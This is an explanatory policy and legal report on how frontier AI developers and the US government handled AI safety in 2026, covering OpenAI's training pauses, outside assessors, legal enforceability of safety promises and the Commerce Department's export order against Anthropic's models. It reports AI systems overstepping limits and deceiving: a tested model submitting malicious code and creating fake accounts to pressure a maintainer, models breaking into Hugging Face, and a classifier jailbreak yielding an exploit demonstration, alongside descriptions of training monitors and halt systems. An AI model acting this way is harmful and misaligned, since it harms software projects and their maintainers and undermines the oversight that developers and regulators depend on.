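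Williams and Freund think the problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, will try to match a competitor's stronger ones where the cost is comparable, and now publishes regular risk reports that can cover models it uses only internally. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause could have done some good even if nobody else joined in, because it would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then defended the release would not have the same effect.

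Anthropic's reasoning is persuasive, but it applies to any promise to stop that a company makes on its own. If a company can't reasonably keep such a promise while its rivals carry on, the public can't count on it when it matters most. Anthropic comes close to this conclusion in its policy, where it suggests that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. The companies could instead promise jointly to slow down, but chatbot subscribers have already sued four of them, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

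### Two incidents in July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, this argument was mostly about models that a company might release. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, though no customer had misused them. OpenAI responded by changing how it ran models in its own research clusters. It acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools.

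The other incident happened while the British government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

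A veto over releases would not have stopped either case. In the British case, the danger arose because an official body was testing a model at full strength, which is what supporters of mandatory vetting want. A law requiring more of these tests would also have to set rules for containing them.

OpenAI had also found limits to release testing that month. It gave some staff a model trained to work on long tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. The limited internal deployment served as a test, and the company acted on the result without an outside order.

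### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's framework. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

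OpenAI also changed how it supervises training. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. Some of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's motives accurately. OpenAI said that it knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

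A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. The company prepares safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

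This is the best recent evidence for the voluntary approach. No law required OpenAI to stop, and stopping put it at a disadvantage against rivals that release new models every few weeks. The company also acted on training and internal use, which most proposed vetoes would not cover.

The pauses were partial, however, and OpenAI chose when to end them. Its 2025 framework had called for halting development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some work, let the rest continue under stricter controls, and judged for itself whether those controls were adequate. At the same time it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical for hacking. The new safeguards may well justify the release, but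 no statute required OpenAI to get approval from anyone outside the company.

Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The institute had switched off some of the guardrails for the British test in July, so the test does not refute Anthropic's claim, but it shows how much depends on the guardrails working.

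### Outside assessors

One response to these doubts is outside review. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help criminals or competitors if it were published, so the company shows it to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. The METR team has company hardware and desks, and can observe a model during training instead of receiving it once finished. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

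Anthropic has given six METR employees internal access, but it normally withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also decides what falls into them. METR is then allowed to tell readers how much access it had.

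In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms in its statement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, give OpenAI somewhat more control over when the assessors publish.

| Arrangement | What the assessor sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic, on the October terms | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR publishes without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories. |
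| Anthropic's evaluators at the earliest stage | What Anthropic chooses to supply for a narrow question | Anthropic must approve publication. |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | An unpublished version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither. |
| METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and did so heavily. |
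| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Material within a scope agreed with each | Assessors publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. |

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In October it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. 春夏冬 reports that unpublished examples of past misbehaviour had convinced METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public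 information suggested.

The November study is less reassuring about how much the public will learn. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company explained that the information could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry, because helping rivals go faster would defeat the purpose of a safety report, but readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking the evidence themselves. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning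 threshold.

An outside opinion on whether a model has reached a threshold is valuable, particularly when the company has a commercial reason to conclude that it has not. METR can tell the public that Anthropic is wrong, but it cannot make Anthropic stop, and Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no regulator behind it that can order the company to change course. An assessor also needs the developer's permission to access any closed model. Open-weight models don't require this, and METR has tested some from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

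Who pays the evaluator also matters. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are also no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

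In a voluntary accord signed in September, leading developers promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. Anthropic has also made some of its internal rules stricter. Since April, according to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. These checks are useful and go beyond what Anthropic promised in 2023, but developers still decide whether to release their models.

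### When a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The agency does not have to show that the company meant to mislead them.

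The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2012 it settled such a case with Facebook, which accepted an order about its future conduct. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. This sequence is typical because the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under section 5, and must first obtain an order that the company then breaks.

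The same reasoning could apply if a developer advertised that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests. A promise to pause would be harder to enforce. The agency would have to show that customers understood the promise as firm and cared about it when they chose the product. An escape clause or the phrase "not hard commitments" would help the company's defence. Even a successful case might not stop a release. If a court ordered the developer to stop misleading people, the developer could comply by withdrawing the promise.

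This gives companies an incentive to promise less. A developer that openly drops a commitment before it is due, as Anthropic did in February, is in a stronger position under deception law than one that leaves the commitment on its website and quietly ignores it. Customers benefit from that honesty, but dropping the commitment still removes the safeguard.

People have tried to use these laws against AI companies. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4 under section 5. The agency began investigating OpenAI that summer, but GPT-4 stayed on sale. The FTC has also acted against exaggerated advertising, such as a company's claim to have built a robot lawyer. Each state also has its own law against deceptive business practices, which its attorney general can enforce and customers can often sue under. In October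 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Those suits concern harm to users, especially children. No one in these cases asked a court to make a developer keep a promise to pause.

Contract law is narrower, because a company that publishes a policy has not usually made a contract with its readers, who have given nothing in return. A large customer, or a government department buying a model, could write the policy into its purchase agreement and sue if the developer broke it. The public would have no claim, and courts normally award money for a breach and leave the product on the market. An agreement with an outside assessor might have more effect, since it could give the assessor an enforceable right to publish its findings.

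Investors could also use federal securities law, which forbids false or misleading statements that would matter to someone buying or selling a company's shares, even if the company is private. Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could argue that a developer had exaggerated its safety controls. They would have to show that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and courts tend to dismiss vague statements of good intentions as sales talk.

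The nearest precedent is the SEC's lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds, filed after Russian hackers broke into its software. SolarWinds had published a statement about its security practices on its website. In 2024 a judge threw out most of the case but allowed the fraud claim about that statement to proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The SEC has also penalised investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases were simpler than one about a safety framework would be, because the advisers were describing what they already did.

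Legislators can avoid most of these difficulties by requiring frameworks by law, as California has. Developers have responded by writing separate compliance documents. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and EU law, and Williams and Freund mention a similar framework at Anthropic. A company can keep commitments that go further than the law requires in its voluntary policy, which it remains free to revise.

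## The June 2026 export-control order, and other federal powers that might be used

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to release Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make the company withdraw it, along with a less restricted version called Mythos 5. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export-control law against a particular frontier model. Anthropic began restoring general access within three weeks, and no court has ruled on whether the order was legal.

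### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything resembling a cyberattack. Before the launch, the US government, the British AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to bypass these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

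Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* explains that he already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

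A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to comply. It required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. The British institute, which had been evaluating them, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

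On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

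In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, which gives these promises an enforcement mechanism that the company's earlier ones lacked. But Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the specific terms of the promises are secret and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and no appeal procedure. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a company suing over the order, but its criticism is about what the letter omits.

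Several accounts of these events contain errors. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) gives Mythos 5 an April release date, confusing it with Mythos Preview. In one passage it also treats the government's voluntary review framework as a reaction to the Anthropic order, although the executive order creating that framework came earlier, on 2 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts Lutnick's second letter one week after the first, although the dates it gives are two weeks apart. EFF, a digital-rights group, attributes the export controls to an executive order, but the Commerce Department imposed them.

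### The government's account and Anthropic's

Lutnick's letter cited "an unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would use the models, as Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* notes. The letter did not mention hacking. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest early version of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He said officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause.

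In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body.

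Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It then tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were sufficient grounds for recalling a model, no developer could release a new one.

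Anthropic also argued that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a user who gets past them may gain only help with routine work. That is plausible, but Anthropic decides how wide the margin is, and an official who saw Fable complete a task it was supposed to refuse could reasonably wonder what else would get through. Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match the examples in the report, but they provide less evidence about what a skilled attacker might have achieved by developing the technique further.

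The government's case has a larger gap, because the government published no evidence when it imposed the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the Secretary had treated as inadequate. Both judgments could be right if a model this capable needs even stronger safeguards, but nobody had said how strong they needed to be. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts more ordinary programming work.

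Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. An official could use such a scale to explain why one jailbreak justifies a recall and another doesn't. But the companies drafting it would be subject to any rule based on it, so a regulator would want its own view of where to set the thresholds.

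Cooperating with government testers did not protect Anthropic. The testers had no legal power to clear a model for release, although CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, says the government had "reviewed and cleared" Fable 5 before launch. Under a licensing statute, Anthropic would have held an approval that officials would have had to revoke, presumably with reasons.

### How a private letter became a worldwide ban

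The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no licence, but the bureau can require one by adding an item to a public control list or by deciding that particular exports are too likely to reach a dangerous user.

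In an is-informed letter, the bureau tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect without public notice or a period for comment. The bureau has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. One department can act alone within hours because, as Kessler told the House committee, such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

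Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in a listed country, such as China or Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One example it lists is informing a person that a licence is required, so the statute gave some support for using a private letter.

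An export rule can also apply to people who never leave the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States.

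The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company would have had to identify them. An internet address may show where a user is, but not their nationality. Many requests also come through other companies' products or automated agents, so the developer may not know who the user is. With 90 minutes to comply and the threat of criminal penalties, Anthropic had no safe way to cut off only foreigners.

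The order was legal only if the regulations covered the models, giving a foreigner access counted as an export, and the risk justified a worldwide rule.

### Whether a model is "technology"

The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick didn't identify any other item that required Fable or Mythos. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had added certain model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration never enforced the rule. The bureau formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

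Commerce can answer that an item doesn't have to be on the control list, because section 744.22(b) applies to anything subject to the regulations. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the weights themselves fit the definition well. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable. A control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights, possibly including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

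Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could count as technology instead. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack, the model's answer may be information needed to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already control. This reading fits the danger much better, but it would justify controls only on particular answers. Lutnick restricted the whole model, so a customer in Toronto could not use Fable 5 even to edit a contract.

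The regulations also exempt software that a company has already published. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a plausible defence for Anthropic. If letting people use Fable counts as releasing the model to them, Anthropic had arguably released it to the public before the letter arrived. Commerce could reply that the public received only the model's answers, not the model, but that would undercut its claim that access is an export. The defence would not have applied to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

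### Whether remote access is an export

Commerce's legal position is weaker here, because its own bureau had long taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau concluded that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions are still on its website, and companies rely on them, according to Mayer Brown. Someone using Fable sends a request and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The bureau also said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

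Congress seems to have shared that reading. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise the bureau to control foreigners' remote access to items the regulations cover. Its supporters would have had little reason to pass it if the bureau already had that power. Still, legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Commerce could also argue that the advisory opinions dealt with ordinary cloud software and were written years before any program could write an exploit on request.

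A more substantial reply is that access does transfer technology, though slowly, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and use the answers to reproduce some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has itself accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of extracting abilities from its models by systematically querying them.

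Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable a release. The analogy is less useful for users abroad, because sending them object code can be an export. But Anthropic does not send its customers the model's code in any form. Distillation also takes a huge number of requests, so it would justify limits on suspicious accounts more readily than a ban on one Canadian programmer.

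The bureau was more cautious in November, when it wrote a general rule on remote access. It wanted to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending chips to data centres that supply those companies with large amounts of computing power. Because the rule controls the shipment of the chips, the bureau did not have to treat their remote use as an export. The rule covers computing power and not access to models, so the bureau did not concede the point in Anthropic's case by issuing it. But the rule shows that the bureau can regulate remote use without stretching the meaning of "export".

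### The worldwide scope

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a licence requirement this broad unprecedented. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House raised the same issue on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding, and asked whether Commerce had gone through the required interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology.

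The government's best answer is that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales, and an online service is easier to divert than a shipment of chips. A Chinese intelligence officer could rent a server in Canada or open an account through a company in Singapore. If a developer can't tell who its users are, a ban limited to listed countries would stop only users who didn't hide their location. This argument is reasonable for anonymous accounts but poor for the British institute and Anthropic's own staff, whose identities the company knew. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted the staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5, which suggests that he could have written a narrower order from the start.

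The order was also oddly narrow, since it applied to only one developer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if such restrictions are legal and necessary, the government should apply them to other companies' models with similar abilities. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to do so. Commerce may lawfully address an is-informed letter to one company, which is the purpose of such letters. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable, restricting Fable alone would not have kept those abilities from a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time over being designated a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected that the government was singling it out.

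### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit against the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order. It also said it would seek a preliminary injunction to suspend the order during the case. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind while AI is advancing so quickly cannot catch up.

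Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its export-law claim was essentially the objection to treating access as an export. Challenges to federal agencies are usually brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are unreasonable or poorly explained. However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from such review. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, and a weak explanation for the order might not have been enough.

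Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion might have been able to continue, because courts sometimes decide a dispute after the government has backed down if the government could easily do the same thing again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to do so. But a small company that has its service back has little reason to keep paying lawyers to settle a legal question for others.

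Anthropic was not a party to the suit and did not bring its own challenge to the export order. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in its position may get faster and better results by negotiating. That is probably right for any one company, since Anthropic got the controls on both models lifted in 18 days and will need the Commerce Department's goodwill for its next release. But if every developer negotiates, the department can keep using a doubtful power without a judge ever examining it.

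### What an export order can and cannot stop

The order took Fable 5 off the market because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. During the dispute, the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship. If Anthropic becomes able to check nationality reliably, a similar order would block foreigners from using the model but leave Americans, including American criminals, with full access. Such an order also would not stop Anthropic from training a dangerous model or letting its American employees use it.

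An export order would do even less about open weights, because the regulations exempt published software. Commerce had no power over Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that matched Fable on Amazon's examples.

The threat may still influence developers beyond what the government can legally enforce. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary review. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told Axios she wants an expert agency that works closely with developers, and regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. Officials would then have their own evidence before a rival or an investor complained, and would be under less pressure to rush a decision just before a launch.

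### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry towards military needs. Presidents now use it much more widely. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises it as a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use money under the Act to increase oil refinery output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

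Under the Act, the government can also require a company to fill defence orders before its other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand reports and inspect records when it needs information to administer the Act.

President Biden used that information power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Act to compel developers to report. That September, Commerce proposed a rule to require regular reports but never finalized it, and President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*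 points out that the administration thereby discarded a tool for finding the kind of risk that alarmed it in June 2026.

A future president could revive the reporting requirement without new legislation. The legal case is reasonable, because section 705 explicitly covers reports and the armed forces increasingly depend on these models. Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress granted the power to help the government manage defence production, not to continuously supervise a commercial product. No court settled the argument. Requiring a developer to run new tests or hand over an unreleased model would be harder to justify, since the section is about obtaining information and records that the government needs for the Act's purposes.

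The Act is a poor basis for blocking a release. A president might order a developer to reserve computing capacity for the Pentagon, which could delay a public launch if capacity were short. But the president can use the Act to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and critical to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. Advanced chips might satisfy that test, but a finished model is harder to describe as scarce, because a company can copy it at almost no cost. A more basic problem is that the Act is meant to secure supplies the country needs, while those who want to block a model argue that nobody should have it yet.

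### The emergency powers act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American economic sanctions. It lets the president declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and then prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals. The Treasury Department usually carries out the prohibitions.

In one respect, this law suits AI models better than export law. American sanctions on Russia already forbid some cloud-based services, so the Treasury would not have to argue that using a model remotely is an export. But the law has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. The essay also discusses a 2019 emergency order on threats to American information technology. That order concerns technology coming into the country from foreign adversaries, so it would be an awkward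 basis for stopping an American company from serving customers in Canada.

The largest obstacle is an exemption known as the Berman Amendment. It forbids the president to use the Act to restrict, directly or indirectly, trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok largely because of this exemption. Language models mostly produce text, and Legion argued in its suit that the exemption protected Fable and its answers.

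The government would have a serious reply, because Treasury rules protect material that already exists, and a model writes its answer only after a user asks. An answer from Fable could therefore be more like a report that a consultant writes for a foreign client than a book that already exists. The TikTok cases don't resolve this, because they concerned videos that people had already made and wanted to share. Legion withdrew before a judge considered the argument. Even if the government won on that point, the Act would let it restrict dealings with foreigners, but a developer could still release the model to Americans.

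## The federal voluntary review and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6

None of these laws clearly lets officials demand an unreleased model and test it, so the federal government asks developers for access. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this in 2024, and three more developers joined them in May 2026. The 2024 agreements give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing test results and did not include every frontier developer. In June, President Trump ordered a further voluntary review, focused on hacking. Before the details of that review were ready, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

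### Why the government had to ask

While the administration was still considering a review system, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a law that could make review compulsory and found none. They quickly dismissed the emergency powers act and the Communications Act of 1934 because they thought courts would reject stretching either law that far. They considered the Defense Production Act at greater length, but concluded that its power to collect information from companies was a poor basis for forcing a company to hand over an AI model.

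Ball and Frazier thought a voluntary system could achieve most of what was needed anyway. A developer would give CAISI a model with new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model put important computer systems at risk, it would tell CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. CISA's director could then decide that a serious incident was imminent and use an existing emergency fund to help likely victims repair their systems. Nobody would block the model, but defenders would get some warning. Ball and Frazier expected developers to cooperate because no company wants to skip a federal test and then see criminals use its model, and because cooperation might prevent a compulsory scheme.

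Their list of possible laws did not include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later. Their legal argument still holds, because an export order can restrict who uses a model but can't make a developer submit one for testing. However, the order gave developers a new reason to agree to officials' requests.

### Executive Order 14409

Compulsory review had some support inside the White House. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May, Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, worried that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the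 former White House adviser, dropped his opposition when the period fell to 30 days.

Trump signed the shorter version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs several agencies to develop a classified method of measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The definition does not consider a model's skill at designing biological weapons.

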